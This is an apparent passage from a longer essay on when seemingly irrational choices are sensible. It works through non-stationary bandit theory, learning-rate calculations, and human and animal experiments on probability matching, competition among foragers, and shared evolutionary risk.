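Statisticians call a process stationary if any given run of outcomes has the same probability whenever the run starts. Bandit theorists usually make a stronger assumption, that each option's rewards are independent draws from one distribution that never changes. Suppose one button gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and before every trial there is a 1% chance that they swap odds. If nobody knows which button started with the better odds, the probabilities are the same on trial 1 and on trial 1,000, so the process is stationary. It fails the stronger condition because each button's own odds move between 0.7 and 0.3. The benchmark of 0.70 for always pressing left assumes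 a fixed world, meaning one that meets the stronger condition.

Some worlds change gradually, as when a fishing spot gets poorer by small steps and last month's catch becomes a less reliable guide. In others, rewards stay constant for a while and then change abruptly at unknown moments, called breakpoints. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) studies this case. After a breakpoint, what the agent had learned about the changed option is misleading. In a third kind of world, the options themselves come and go, as with a ripe fruit that may be worth as much as ever but may not be there in an hour.

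An agent can also know in advance that a change is coming. *Normative decision rules in changing environments* (Barendregt, Gold and colleagues, 2022) derives the best policy for an observer who must decide which of two sources produced some noisy evidence, and who knows when the reward for a correct answer will change. If the reward starts very low and will rise, the observer should wait for the rise, even if it is already sure of the answer. If the reward starts very high and will fall, the observer should answer just before the fall, even if it is still unsure. Many models of decision making assume that people answer once their evidence reaches a fixed threshold. By that standard, the first policy looks like needless delay and the second like guessing. On a task in which rewards and evidence changed within each trial, the adaptive policy described people's response times better than a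 fixed threshold did.

### How much the newest observation should count

Drift is the easiest kind of change to calculate. Take a quantity that nobody can see directly, such as the average catch at a fishing spot. At each step it moves by a random amount with mean zero and variance q. The learner then receives an observation, which equals the quantity plus random noise with variance r, and updates:

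new estimate = old estimate + K × (observation − old estimate).

K is the weight on the newest observation. Setting K to 1 gives the recency rule that beat Google Flu Trends, while setting it to 1/n at the nth observation gives the plain average of all observations so far.

The best K depends on how uncertain the old estimate is. Let P be its expected squared error just before the observation arrives. To combine two independent, unbiased sources, the learner should weight each in proportion to the error of the other. This gives K = P/(P + r) and leaves an error of Pr/(P + r). Then the quantity moves again, which adds q. In the long run the reduction and the increase cancel out, so P = Pr/(P + r) + q. Multiplying out gives P² − qP − qr = 0, whose positive solution is

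P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2.

For r = 1 and q = 0.1, P is about 0.37 and K about 0.27. Each observation counts 27% less than the one after it, and the latest ten carry about 96% of the total weight. A learner who assumes a fixed world gives observation 100 a weight of only 0.01. The two learners' expected squared errors just after observation 100 are as follows.

| Learner | Drifting world (q = 0.1) | Fixed world (q = 0) |
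|---|---|---|
| Assumes drift, K = 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Assumes a fixed world, K = 1/n | 3.3 | 0.01 |

In the drifting world, the plain average of n observations has an error of q(n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n) + r/n. For n = 100 that is 3.28 + 0.01, so almost all of the error comes from outdated observations. The error keeps growing with more data, reaching about 33 by observation 1,000. In the fixed world, the drift learner's error stops improving at rK/(2 − K), or about 0.16, because the learner keeps discarding good evidence. Giving extra weight to recent evidence is therefore an error when q is zero but correct when q is 0.1.

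At observation 100, wrongly assuming a fixed world adds about 3.0 to the squared error, compared with about 0.15 for wrongly assuming drift. A learner choosing between these two rules should therefore use the drift rule if it thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that the world drifts at this rate.

That figure depends on the speed of the drift. If q is 0.001, the plain average still does fairly well at observation 100, with an error of 0.043 against 0.031 for the best constant K. The best K depends only on the ratio of q to r, so noisier observations should get less weight. Raising r from 1 to 4 while q stays at 0.1 lowers the best K from 0.27 to 0.15. Someone who changes their mind after every result is therefore making a mistake when there is a lot of noise and little drift, even though the world does change.

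### Whether return visits pay

The drift learner gets an observation at every step whatever it does, but an agent in a bandit problem has to give up a turn on the option it currently thinks is best to find out whether a neglected one has improved.

Suppose the left button always gives a reward on 70% of presses. The right button used to give one on 30%, but that rate may have risen permanently to 90%. A player with 500 trials left could test the right button five times, stay with it if all five presses win, and otherwise return to the left button for the remaining trials. If the right button has not changed, the test loses 2 rewards on average, plus about half a reward from the small risk that five lucky wins mislead the player. If it has changed, the test gains about 59 rewards on average. The player should therefore run the test if the chance of a change exceeds about 4%. With only 20 trials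 left, the chance would have to exceed 42%. Testing can therefore make sense early in a session but be wasteful near the end, so continuing to test until the last trial is harder to justify than testing at the start.

This calculation assumes the player has some idea of what the change would look like. Garivier and Moulines proved a more general result, their Theorem 13, which shows that any policy with very low regret in a fixed world must have high regret in some changing world.

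Take a fixed world with one best option, and pick one of the worse options, which the agent will tend to neglect. Let R be the agent's expected regret over T rounds in this world, and N the expected number of times it tries the neglected option. Now divide the T rounds into equal stretches. In one of them, chosen at random, the neglected option becomes better than all the others, with an average reward that exceeds the former best by δ. Afterwards it returns to normal. One more quantity, α, measures how much a single try reveals about whether the option has improved. (Formally, α is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new reward distributions.) The theorem applies if N lies between 64/(9α) and T/(4α), and it states that

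expected regret in the changing world ≥ C × T/R,

where C is a positive constant that depends on the reward distributions but not on T. Because this is an average over the possible stretches, there is at least one particular changing world in which the agent does that badly. With the constants simplified, the proof runs as follows.

1. Each try of the neglected option in the fixed world costs at least the gap between its average reward and the best option's. So N is at most R divided by the gap, and an agent with low regret must try the option rarely.
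2. If a stretch lasts τ rounds, the agent normally tries the option n = Nτ/T times in an average stretch.
3. The agent can notice the improvement only by trying the option. Its behaviour in the changed stretch therefore can't differ much from its normal behaviour if n is small. A standard inequality puts the expected number of tries in the changed stretch at no more than n + τ√(αn/2).
4. Choose τ = T/(2αN), which makes αn equal to 1/2 and the square root equal to 1/2. The agent then misses the improved option for about half of the stretch and loses at least δ each time, for a total of about δT/(4αN).
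5. Replacing N by its upper limit from step 1 gives C × T/R, with C equal to about δ × gap/(4α).

The upper limit on N restricts the theorem to options the agent rarely tries, since an agent that often tries an option will soon notice a change. The lower limit keeps the stretch from being longer than the session.

In the two-button example, suppose an agent presses right 50 times in a million trials, which loses it 20 rewards. If the right button pays 90% during the changed stretch, δ is 0.2 and α is about 1.03, so the stretch lasts about 9,700 trials. The agent normally presses right only once in every two stretches of that length. When the change comes, it loses more than 960 rewards on average. An agent that presses right 1,000 times loses 400 rewards in the fixed world, but the same argument shows only that it loses at least about 48 in the changing one.

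Theorists recommend upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules for fixed worlds. A UCB rule makes an optimistic estimate of each option's value by adding a bonus to its average reward so far, and chooses the option with the highest estimate. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the option more often. In a fixed world, UCB tries each inferior option a number of times proportional to the logarithm of T, which is the best possible rate. Because it does so well there, the theorem implies that its regret in some changing world is at least of order T/log T, which is nearly proportional to T.

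For every policy, the larger of the two regrets is at least √(C × T). Within the theorem's limits on N, this is because the two regrets multiply to at least C × T. Outside those limits, the agent either tries the neglected option so often that its regret in the fixed world is large, or so seldom that it will probably miss the change. For the two buttons over a million trials, no policy can keep both regrets below about 139, but a policy built only for the fixed world can reduce its regret there to about 16. An observer who uses 16 as the benchmark will conclude that an agent with a regret of 139 explores far too much, even though the extra exploration may be reasonable protection against a single temporary change. If changes keep coming at a steady rate, the agent has to keep exploring for as long as it plays.

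### Slow to change its mind

An agent can also explore and still respond badly to what it finds. In one of Garivier and Moulines' simulations, which ran for 10,000 rounds, three options gave a reward 50%, 30% and 40% of the time, except that the third rose to 90% between rounds 3,000 and 5,000. UCB found the improved option quickly, because it had rarely tried that option and its estimate was still uncertain. But after round 5,000 it took a very long time to go back to the first option, because its average for the third still included the rounds at 90%.

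In *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) call this effect belief inertia and show how much an agent can lose when the rewards change just once. One rule tries every option equally often and then commits to the one that did best. With two options, it loses at least half of the T rewards at stake if the rewards change right after it commits. Another common rule usually picks the option with the best average but explores at random a fixed share of the time. It can lose at least T/8, whatever the share.

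Their example for UCB is more surprising, because UCB never stops comparing its options. At first both options give zero reward, so UCB alternates between them and its exploration bonuses shrink. Then one starts to give a reward of 1 and the other a much smaller reward, Δ. If UCB happens to try the poorer option first after the change, that option's average rises above zero while the better one's stays at zero. If Δ and the time of the change are chosen suitably, UCB then stays with the poorer option until the end, and for large T the expected regret exceeds 0.15T.

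The natural remedy is to forget old observations. Garivier and Moulines analyse a version of UCB that uses only the latest observations, and they prove that with the right window its regret grows no faster than √(T log T) for a fixed number of breakpoints. But Mendelson and Tadmor prove that every window has a worst-case regret of at least order T^(2/3), even with at most one breakpoint. A short window discards evidence that the agent needs to tell similar options apart, and a long one keeps misleading evidence for too long. The two results are compatible because Garivier and Moulines hold the differences between options fixed as T grows, whereas Mendelson and Tadmor choose the hardest difference for each T. Another algorithm, EXP3.S, achieves regret of about √T in the same class of worlds, so the shortfall comes from the windowed rule. A benchmark that accounts for change can therefore reveal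 a flaw that the fixed benchmark hid.

### What people and animals do

People seem to expect change even where there is none. When they press one button for a small "o" and another for a large "O", they respond faster and make fewer errors if the new letter continues a recent run of repetitions or alternations, even though the order is random. Yu and Cohen (2008), in *Sequential effects*, compared two explanations using data from six people who each did 840 trials and then 720 more. In their fixed-belief model, a person assumes that repetitions have a constant probability and gradually learns it, so later trials hardly change the estimate and the effect of recent runs should fade. In their dynamic-belief model, the person assumes that the probability may change at any time, so recent runs continue to affect the estimate.

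The effect was just as strong in the second half as in the first, as the dynamic model predicts. The influence of past trials also faded roughly exponentially, much as it does for the drift learner. Under the best fit, people act as if the probability has a 23% chance of being redrawn on each trial, or about once every four trials. Few natural processes change that fast. Yu and Cohen show that the habit lowers accuracy in the laboratory, but they defend it as suited to the environment that formed it, since truly random sequences may be rare outside experiments.

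*Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* offers another explanation. In its experiment, people predicted random binary events whose fixed probability ranged from 0.05 to 0.95, and their predictions still followed recent outcomes. If holding a precise belief takes limited mental resources, the best strategy within those limits is to let old observations fade exponentially, even for someone who never expects a change. A version of this model also reproduced cases where past outcomes made people more likely to predict the opposite outcome. Exponential forgetting alone therefore does not show that a person believes in a changing world.

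Experiments that vary the amount of change provide stronger evidence. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007), 18 people chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct on each trial. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the probabilities switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants had the volatile phase first. The researchers estimated each person's learning rate, which corresponds to K in the drift example, and found that it was higher in the volatile phase.

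A Bayesian learner that inferred the volatility from the outcomes had learning rates similar to the participants' in both phases. It also predicted their choices better than simpler models did, including ones with a separate learning rate fitted to each person in each phase. This is good evidence that people adjust to the amount of change. It is weaker evidence about what they assume by default, because the researchers told the participants that the odds depended only on recent outcomes.

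Later findings are mixed. In *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World*, average learning rates were 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. Learning rates should rise with volatility, as they did here, but 0.39 is high for an unchanging world, where a learner who trusted that nothing would change would let the rate fall towards zero. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* calls the evidence "equivocal", since some studies have found lower learning rates under greater volatility. One difficulty is that noise and change both produce surprises but require opposite responses. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, 70 people faced volatility and noise that varied separately. The paper concludes that people respond sensibly to approximate estimates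 of uncertainty.

Rats also change how fast they learn. According to *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate*, their learning rates were higher in the first ten trials of a block than in the last ten, across 2,630 blocks. A learner should learn faster early in a block if the odds tend to change between blocks but not within them.

Budgerigars behave more like Yu and Cohen's participants. Lyu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Switching costs in stochastic environments drive the emergence of matching behaviour*, gave each of 18 birds 100 trials with two food cups, only one of which held millet. The chance that the millet was in the better cup was fixed for each bird at 50%, 60% or 75%. The birds chose each cup about as often as it held food. A memory that put about 63% of the weight on the latest two trials fitted their choices best, which corresponds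 to a weight of 0.39 on the newest trial. By the formula for K, that weight would be about right if the drift's variance were a quarter of the noise's, though the formula is only a rough guide when outcomes are either food or no food.

Budgerigars come from the dry interior of Australia, where food and water vary greatly by place and season. A short memory may well suit them there. But the experiment did not measure how fast their food supply changes, or compare them with birds from a more stable habitat, so the ecological explanation remains a hypothesis.

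A simulation can test that kind of explanation by controlling the environment in which behavior evolves. Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, let populations of 100 artificial animals with small neural networks evolve for 1,000 generations. The animals had to predict a repeating string of digits, two-thirds of them 1s and one-third 0s, so the correct answer changed predictably from trial to trial. Animals with larger networks learned the short strings almost perfectly. The researchers then shuffled the digits at random. The successful animals kept predicting 1 two-thirds of the time and were right on only about 56% of trials, as expected from probability matching. Animals that had never learned their strings predicted 1 every time and were right on about 67%.

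So the better learners did worse in the random test. Their ability to find patterns was still worth having, because finding a pattern raises accuracy from 67% to 100%, while looking for one that does not exist lowers it from 67% to 56%. If an animal always finds a pattern that exists and always matches when there is none, searching improves its average accuracy as long as more than one sequence in four has a pattern.

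An animal that could recognise a random sequence and stop searching would do better still. Feher da Silva and Baldo doubt that their networks could evolve this ability in a world where every string was learnable, and they point out that it is hard to know when to give up. Their model shows how sensible selection could produce probability matching, but not that this is why people match.

### Options that vanish and return

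Even transitivity, the rule that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, can mislead an observer when the available options change, and not just their rewards. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, prove that an animal can break the rule while getting food at the highest possible rate, because the foods in front of it also indicate what it will be able to eat soon.

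An example with three foods shows how this can happen. A snail gives 4 units of energy and takes five minutes to eat, a grub gives 3 units and takes two minutes, and a berry gives 1 unit and takes one minute. Berries are always available where they grow. Snails and grubs turn up in only 5% of the minutes when the animal is free, and they disappear unless it takes them at once. Each place has two of the three foods, and where snails and grubs occur together, they turn up at the same moments.

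- In the place with snails and grubs, the animal spends most of its time waiting, so a long meal costs it little. Taking the snail each time yields 0.167 units per minute and taking the grub yields 0.143, so it should prefer the snail to the grub.
- In the place with grubs and berries, eating only berries yields 1 unit per minute. Taking the grub whenever one appears raises this to 1.05, so it should prefer the grub to the berry.
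- In the place with snails and berries, a snail takes as long as five berries and gives less energy. Taking snails lowers the yield from 1 to 0.96, so it should prefer the berry to the snail.

These preferences form a cycle, yet any other choice would lower the animal's intake. As with the winter forager, the cycle disappears once the description of each option includes what will be available afterwards. McNamara and colleagues add that maximising the rate of food intake is enough to produce the cycle, even without a threat of starvation. The behavioural ecologist Tanya Latty, quoted in BioEd Online's *why irrational choices can be rational*, explains that a forager often has to decide whether to spend time on an item or keep looking, rather than which of several items to eat. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* applies the idea to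 a property developer who renovates one house at a time. Whether a house is worth buying depends on how long it will occupy the developer and what else is likely to come on the market.

The defence holds only if the animal's options affect what comes next. If an experimenter offers each pair once, allows plenty of time and then ends the session, an animal that takes the berry and leaves the snail gives up 3 units of energy, even though it may be following a rule that works well in the wild.

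Starlings make a mistake of this kind. In *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015), six starlings chose between two options, each with a ten-second wait for the outcome. One delivered food 20% of the time and signalled immediately whether food was coming. The other delivered food 50% of the time and gave no useful signal. The birds chose the informative option 99.9% of the time, so they got 60% less food than they could have. They still preferred it when it delivered food only 10% of the time. They understood the signals, since they chose sensibly when the researchers let them pick between the signals directly.

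Vasconcelos and colleagues explain that in the wild, a bird that knows its prey will escape can abandon the chase and look for something else, so the signal is valuable because it saves time. In the experiment, the starling had to wait the full ten seconds anyway. As this explanation predicts, the strong preference did not appear when the information came just before the outcome. There is good evidence both that the rule suits a natural environment and that it fails in the experiment.

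### When the experimenter says that nothing changes

A critic can accept all of this and still object that many experimenters truthfully tell participants that the odds are fixed. Participants who have been told this should stop adapting, even if fish, prey or prices change outside the experiment.

The objection is sound for someone who is certain the experimenter is right. But an instruction is evidence, and participants may reasonably doubt it a little. Because missing a change can lose them far more than an unnecessary check, a little doubt can be enough to justify checking. In the drift example, the drift rule was the better choice if the chance of change was above 5%, and in the example with 500 trials left, the five-press test was worthwhile if it was above 4%. A participant who is 90% sure the experimenter is telling the truth could therefore have good reason to keep watching for change.

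However, doubt about whether the odds are fixed should shrink with experience. Suppose a player initially thinks the odds are equally likely to be fixed or to have a 2% chance of swapping on every trial. If she would notice a swap and sees none in 240 trials, the probability of the second possibility falls from 50% to less than 1%, since 0.98²⁴⁰ is about 0.008. Much rarer swaps would be harder to rule out, but they would also give her much less reason to check.

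The effect of recent runs did not weaken at all over 1,560 random trials, which counts against a full defence of Yu and Cohen's participants. They responded as if the odds changed about every four trials, and they should have had ample evidence to correct that assumption. Yu and Cohen's own simulations show that a learner can estimate the rate of change from the outcomes alone. If people can do this too, it is hard to see why the effect did not weaken.

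People's beliefs about the source of a sequence may matter as much as being told explicitly that the odds are fixed. Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, ran six experiments in which people judged sequences of eight outcomes from a random mechanical device, a person pursuing a goal, or a financial market. The researchers also varied whether participants knew the exact odds, knew only that the odds were one of three possibilities, or did not know them at all. They propose that people's expectations about streaks come from their mental models of the source and depend on how firmly they believe in particular odds. On this account, a participant who expects a streak to continue may be reasoning well from a mistaken idea of the source.

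In *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst makes a related argument about the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. He considers a Bayesian who does not know whether a process is steady, tends to switch or tends to repeat itself. After 50 outcomes from a steady process, this observer on average gives an 83% probability to the process being steady, 14% to it tending to switch and 3% to it tending to repeat, and so puts the chance of a switch at 51.4%. This is a shift towards the gambler's fallacy, but it is too small to justify by itself a gambler's confidence that red is due. It also disappears if the observer knows that the process is steady.

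*People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* reports that people adjust their expectations of future success to how well they have done so far, even when they can see that the events they are predicting are random. It also points out that the instructions in some earlier experiments on the "hot hand", the belief that success breeds success, suggested that prediction was possible. Participants in those experiments had a reason to look for a trend, but people watching an openly random device do not.

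People maximise more in the 70/30 task after learning that the sequence is random, which suggests that part of the adaptation reflects what they believe and part persists regardless. If the remaining part arises because precise beliefs take effort to hold, it may be a sensible way to save effort, but the possibility of change does not justify it. If the extra rewards would have been worth that effort, a participant who accepts that the odds are fixed but still gives the latest outcomes extra weight is making a mistake.

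## When the benchmark leaves out competitors

Even if the odds never change, the value of an option can depend on how many others choose it. The benchmark of 0.70 for always pressing the left button assumes that the player keeps the whole reward. When players split a button's reward, switching from a crowded button to the other one may work much better.

### Ten foragers and two patches

Suppose ten ducks can feed at either of two patches in a pond. One patch supplies 7 units of food an hour and the other supplies 3, and the ducks at a patch share its food equally. If all ten go to the richer patch, each gets 0.7 units an hour, but a duck that moves to the poorer patch gets all 3 units there. More ducks can gain by moving until seven are at the richer patch and three are at the poorer one, when each gets 1 unit. No duck then gains by moving, because an eighth duck at the richer patch would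 get 7/8 of a unit and a fourth at the poorer one would get 3/4.

Ecologists call this the ideal free distribution, in which foragers spread over food patches until none would gain by moving. They are "ideal" because they can tell which patch would give them more food, and "free" because they lose nothing by moving. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best response, meaning it gives that agent the highest payoff given what the others actually do.

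*The ecology of competition* (Pleskac, Conradt and colleagues, 2018) cites studies in which mallards, pike, bumblebees, fishing vessels and job applicants spread out in roughly this way. It also points out that the principle describes groups, not individuals. Seven ducks that always go to the richer patch and three that always go to the poorer one satisfy it, though no duck divides its own visits 70/30.

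Individual matching needs a further assumption, that the ducks cannot coordinate. Suppose n ducks choose at the same moment, each going to the richer patch with the same probability p. At least one duck turns up there with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and whichever ducks do so eat all 7 units between them. Each duck's average share is 1/n of that. Since a duck earns this share only on the fraction p of occasions when it goes there, a visit to the richer patch is worth on average

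7 × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] / (np).

By the same reasoning, a visit to the poorer patch is worth 3 × (1 − pⁿ) / [n(1 − p)]. If the ducks use both patches in equilibrium, these two values must be equal, because otherwise every duck would prefer the patch with the higher value.

With two ducks, a visit to the richer patch is worth at least 3.5 and a visit to the poorer one at most 3, so both ducks should always choose the richer patch. With three ducks, the two patches have equal expected value when 2p² − 12p + 9 = 0, where p is each duck's probability of choosing the richer patch. This gives p ≈ 0.88. Larger groups need a numerical solution.

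| Ducks | Equilibrium probability of choosing the richer patch | Food per duck | Food per duck if all choose the richer patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 1.85 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

*Collective Animal Behavior from Bayesian Estimation and Probability Matching* lists competition for resources among the circumstances in which matching can be optimal. The table shows that there must also be enough rivals. The number needed depends on how much the patches are worth. If they were worth 9 units and 1 unit, even eight ducks should all go to the richer patch, because each would get 9/8 of a unit there, and the poorer patch offers only 1.

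The same numbers apply to the buttons if everyone who pressed the winning button shares a prize of 10 units and players care only about their average winnings. A person in a 70/30 experiment who behaves as if one other player were present should therefore still press left every time.

Even in a large group, matching gives an individual duck no advantage over maximising. At equilibrium, a duck gets the same amount of food on average at either patch, so one that always visits the richer patch eats as much as one that divides its visits. Maximising does badly only when too many other ducks also maximise.

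### A rival who copies

The calculation for two ducks assumes that the other duck also does what is best for itself, but a rival might imitate instead. In *Of matchers and maximizers*, Schulze, van Ravenzwaaij and Newell (2015) ran two experiments in which people repeatedly chose between two options against a computer opponent. For some participants, the opponent probabilistically imitated their choices, which made matching the best strategy. For others, the opponent's choices did not depend on theirs, which made maximising best.

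A simple sharing rule shows how imitation can have this effect. Suppose the winning button pays 1 unit, which the two players split if both pressed it, and the opponent presses left as often as the participant does, with probability q. The participant's average reward per trial is then

0.7q(1 − q/2) + 0.3(1 − q)(1 + q)/2 = 0.15 + 0.7q − 0.5q²,

which is highest at exactly q = 0.7. Matching earns 0.395 per trial and always pressing left earns 0.35, because a participant who always presses left always has company there. If the opponent instead presses left with some fixed probability r, left is worth 0.7(1 − r/2) and right 0.3(1 + r)/2. Left is better whatever r is, so the participant should maximise.

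By the end of the task, participants had settled on the right strategy in both conditions, whether or not the experimenters had told them the odds. Learning models that included a tendency to avoid the competitor described their choices best. This is the most direct evidence that people can match because of a competitor who is actually present, and it counts against the idea that matching is a fixed habit. Scoring everyone against the benchmark for a lone player would have penalized the participants who had worked out how their competitor behaved.

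A related question is whether a rule that suits a group could also produce poor choices in an individual tested alone. In *Competitive foraging, decision making, and the ecological rationality of the matching law*, Seth (2002) compared two simple rules for sampling options. ω-sampling produced both the ideal free distribution in groups and the matching law in individuals, while ε-sampling produced neither, despite earlier claims that it would. Seth concludes that good decisions depend on keeping more than one estimate of what the environment offers.

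His result makes the group explanation plausible for some kinds of matching, but it doesn't apply directly to the buttons, where probability matching violates the matching law.

People also make choices that are still mistakes when the benchmark includes competitors. Chicago Booth's *Why We Have Trouble Winning at ‘Pool-Choice’ Strategy Games* describes an experiment in which people chose one of two pots of money and shared it with everyone else who picked it. About two-thirds picked the smaller pot and got $3.46 each, while those who picked the bigger one got $7.86. With a balanced split, everyone would have got about $5. These figures imply that roughly 45% should have picked the smaller pot.

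The participants had considered their rivals but misjudged them, explaining that other people would be less strategic and would rush to the bigger pot. When the researchers told some participants beforehand that the others were just as smart, the bias disappeared. A researcher using a lone-player benchmark would have correctly judged it a mistake not to take the bigger pot, but could not have traced the mistake to the participants' misjudgment of their rivals.

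### Choosing before a rival does

Rivals can also take an option while an agent is still studying it. In *Adaptive exploration under competitive pressure*, Markant, Phillips and colleagues (2018) describe the problem as balancing learning more about the options against the risk that a competitor claims the best one first.

Suppose one sample lets an agent pick the better of two urns 70% of the time, and a second would raise this to 80%. If a rival chooses first, the agent gets the leftover urn, which is the better one only 30% of the time. Let h be the chance that the rival chooses while the agent takes its second sample. An agent that takes the second sample then gets the better urn with probability 0.8(1 − h) + 0.3h, which exceeds 0.7 only if h is below 0.2. The agent should therefore take the second sample if it has no rival, but not if a rival has a 30% chance of choosing first.

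Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig (2015), in *The Janus face of Darwinian competition*, let populations of 1,024 computer agents evolve strategies for this kind of choice. The urns had average payoffs between 1 and 4. Each agent knew the value of its own urn and could sample another before deciding whether to take it. The researchers varied what a competitor could do:

- With indirect competition, nobody could take the other urn while the agent sampled. Agents evolved to sample often, and more often when an urn's payoffs varied more. They earned 3.12 on average, compared with 2.5 for choosing at random.
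- With direct competition, two agents sampled the same urn, and the game ended as soon as either made a decision. They adjusted less to the variability of the payoffs and earned 3.01.
- With extreme competition, each agent could seize the other's urn and leave its own behind. Agents evolved to decide after a single sample, however variable the payoffs, and earned 2.49.

Hintze and colleagues note that a random chooser would get the last figure too. But it is a poor measure of how well these agents decided, because the two agents always split the same two urns, so any strategy that plays against itself averages 2.5. The useful finding is that the agents decide after a single sample. If a rival decides after one sample, the game ends before an agent can take a second, so deciding after one is a best response. A researcher who assumed that the agent was alone would call that decision hasty.

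*Rivals in the dark* (2014) introduced a competitive sampling game for human players and found that competition drastically reduced how much they searched before choosing. Its simulations showed that minimal search is adaptive when players expect competitors to choose quickly or don't know how long competitors will search. Taking the first option is still a mistake against a slow and careful opponent, so whether a given player searched too little depends on how fast the rivals actually were, or on what the player had reason to think about them.

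In a simulation in *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control* (Tomlin, Rand and colleagues, 2015), speed affected how deliberation evolved. Agents could either eat whatever they found at once or stop and work out how much to store. Deliberation was better for an agent on its own, because storing food evened out its supply. But when a deliberating agent and an automatic one found the same food, the automatic one got it. Deliberation rose and fell in cycles in some simulated populations and died out in others. These results depend on the model's assumption that the faster agent usually wins such contests. Tomlin and colleagues report similar results whenever it wins more than half the time.

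### When a rival can predict the next choice

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose left or right. One wins if they choose the same side and the other wins if they don't. If a player goes left with probability q and the opponent knows q, the player's chance of winning is at most the smaller of q and 1 − q. The player can therefore guarantee at most a 50% chance of winning, by setting q = 0.5.

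Going left half the time is not enough, since a player who strictly alternates does that too and loses every round once the opponent notices the pattern. *Impulsivity and Emotional Dysregulation Predict Choice Behavior During a Mixed-Strategy Game* describes a version in which the computer searched each participant's past choices and results for regularities to exploit. Unpredictable choices protect a player in this game, though they look like noise to someone who assumes that one button is best.

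People seem to mix randomness with prediction. In *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, Kikumoto and Mayr had volunteers play a game based on matching pennies against human or computer opponents, some of them predictable. After a win, players' next choices reflected their beliefs about the opponent's strategy. After a loss, their choices were more random and depended less on earlier rounds. This is reasonable if a loss suggests that the opponent has worked out the player's strategy, but it wastes information when the opponent has a simple, fixed habit.

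An agent that needs to be unpredictable should not always match, and sometimes it should do the opposite. Suppose a lone forager choosing between the patches worth 7 and 3 has to avoid a thief who visits one patch a day and takes everything the forager finds there. If the forager goes to the richer patch with probability q, it averages 7q on days when the thief is at the poorer one and 3(1 − q) on days when the thief is at the richer one. It protects itself best by making these equal, which gives q = 0.3, so it should visit the *poorer* patch 70% of the time. The thief's best strategy is to visit the richer patch 70% of the time. Competition can therefore support near-matching, an even split or the reverse of matching, depending on what the rivals do, so anyone defending an agent on these grounds has to specify its rivals' behavior.

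### Why large prizes tend to be unlikely

Competition also links the size of a reward to the chance of getting it. Pleskac and colleagues derive this link from the ideal free distribution. Suppose 80 boats can fish in either of two bays, each with 10 fish. The fish weigh 1 kg each in the first bay and 3 kg each in the second. The boats spread out in proportion to the total weight of fish in each bay, with 20 in the first and 60 in the second. If each boat can catch at most one fish, its chance of success is 10/20, or 50%, in the first bay and 10/60, or about 17%, in the second. The larger fish are three times as heavy, but a boat is a third as likely to catch one, so its expected catch is half a kilogram in either bay.

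In general, the number of competitors is proportional to the number of rewards times the size of each reward, and each competitor's chance of getting a reward is proportional to the number of rewards divided by the number of competitors. The number of rewards cancels out, so the chance is inversely proportional to reward size.

Markets produce a similar link between prizes and probabilities by pushing gambles towards fair prices. A person offered a bet that costs €2 and pays €100 if some unspecified event occurs can guess the chance of winning as 2/(2 + 100), or about 2%. Pleskac and colleagues call this the risk–reward heuristic and report some evidence that people use it when nobody gives them the odds. Someone who assumes that a large prize is unlikely may look pessimistic in an experiment that assigns prizes and probabilities independently. But the guess is sensible if prizes and probabilities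 are linked wherever that person usually chooses.

Pleskac and colleagues list eight conditions for the link, including that resources are scarce, that rewards within a patch are of similar size, and that competitors can tell good patches from bad ones. The link weakens, for example, as people get worse at telling patches apart. Where the conditions don't hold, the guess should fail and people ought to stop relying on it, which makes the defence testable. The defence covers only missing probabilities, so it doesn't apply to a participant who reads that the chance of winning is 40% and still acts as if it were 2%.

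### Shared risk

A separate evolutionary argument for matching concerns a population that one bad outcome can wipe out. It is easy to confuse with the argument about competition, but it involves no rivals.

*To maximize or randomize?* (Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, 2021) uses a model that Lo developed with Thomas Brennan. Each individual lives for one season and chooses between actions *a* and *b*. In 70% of seasons, everyone who chose *a* has three offspring and everyone who chose *b* has none. In the other 30%, the outcomes are reversed. Always choosing *a* gives an individual the most offspring on average, but if everyone does so, the first season that favors *b* wipes out the population.

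Suppose instead that each individual chooses *a* with an inherited probability f. A large population multiplies by 3f in a good season and by 3(1 − f) in a bad one, so over many seasons its typical growth per generation is

(3f)^0.7 × [3(1 − f)]^0.3.

Setting the derivative of the logarithm of the growth factor to zero gives 0.7/f = 0.3/(1 − f), so f = 0.7. A population of matchers grows by a factor of about 1.63 per generation. The factor is about 1.18 with f = 0.95 and zero with f = 1.

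The result depends on everyone having the same luck. If each individual's good or bad season were independent of everyone else's, a large population of maximisers would grow by a factor of 2.1 per generation, compared with 1.74 for matchers. After ten generations, the maximisers would have grown more than six times as much. A duck in the patch example leaves the crowd because it gets more food for itself, but under shared risk, an individual that chooses *b* lowers its own expected number of offspring. The inherited rule survives because some of its carriers escape every bad season.

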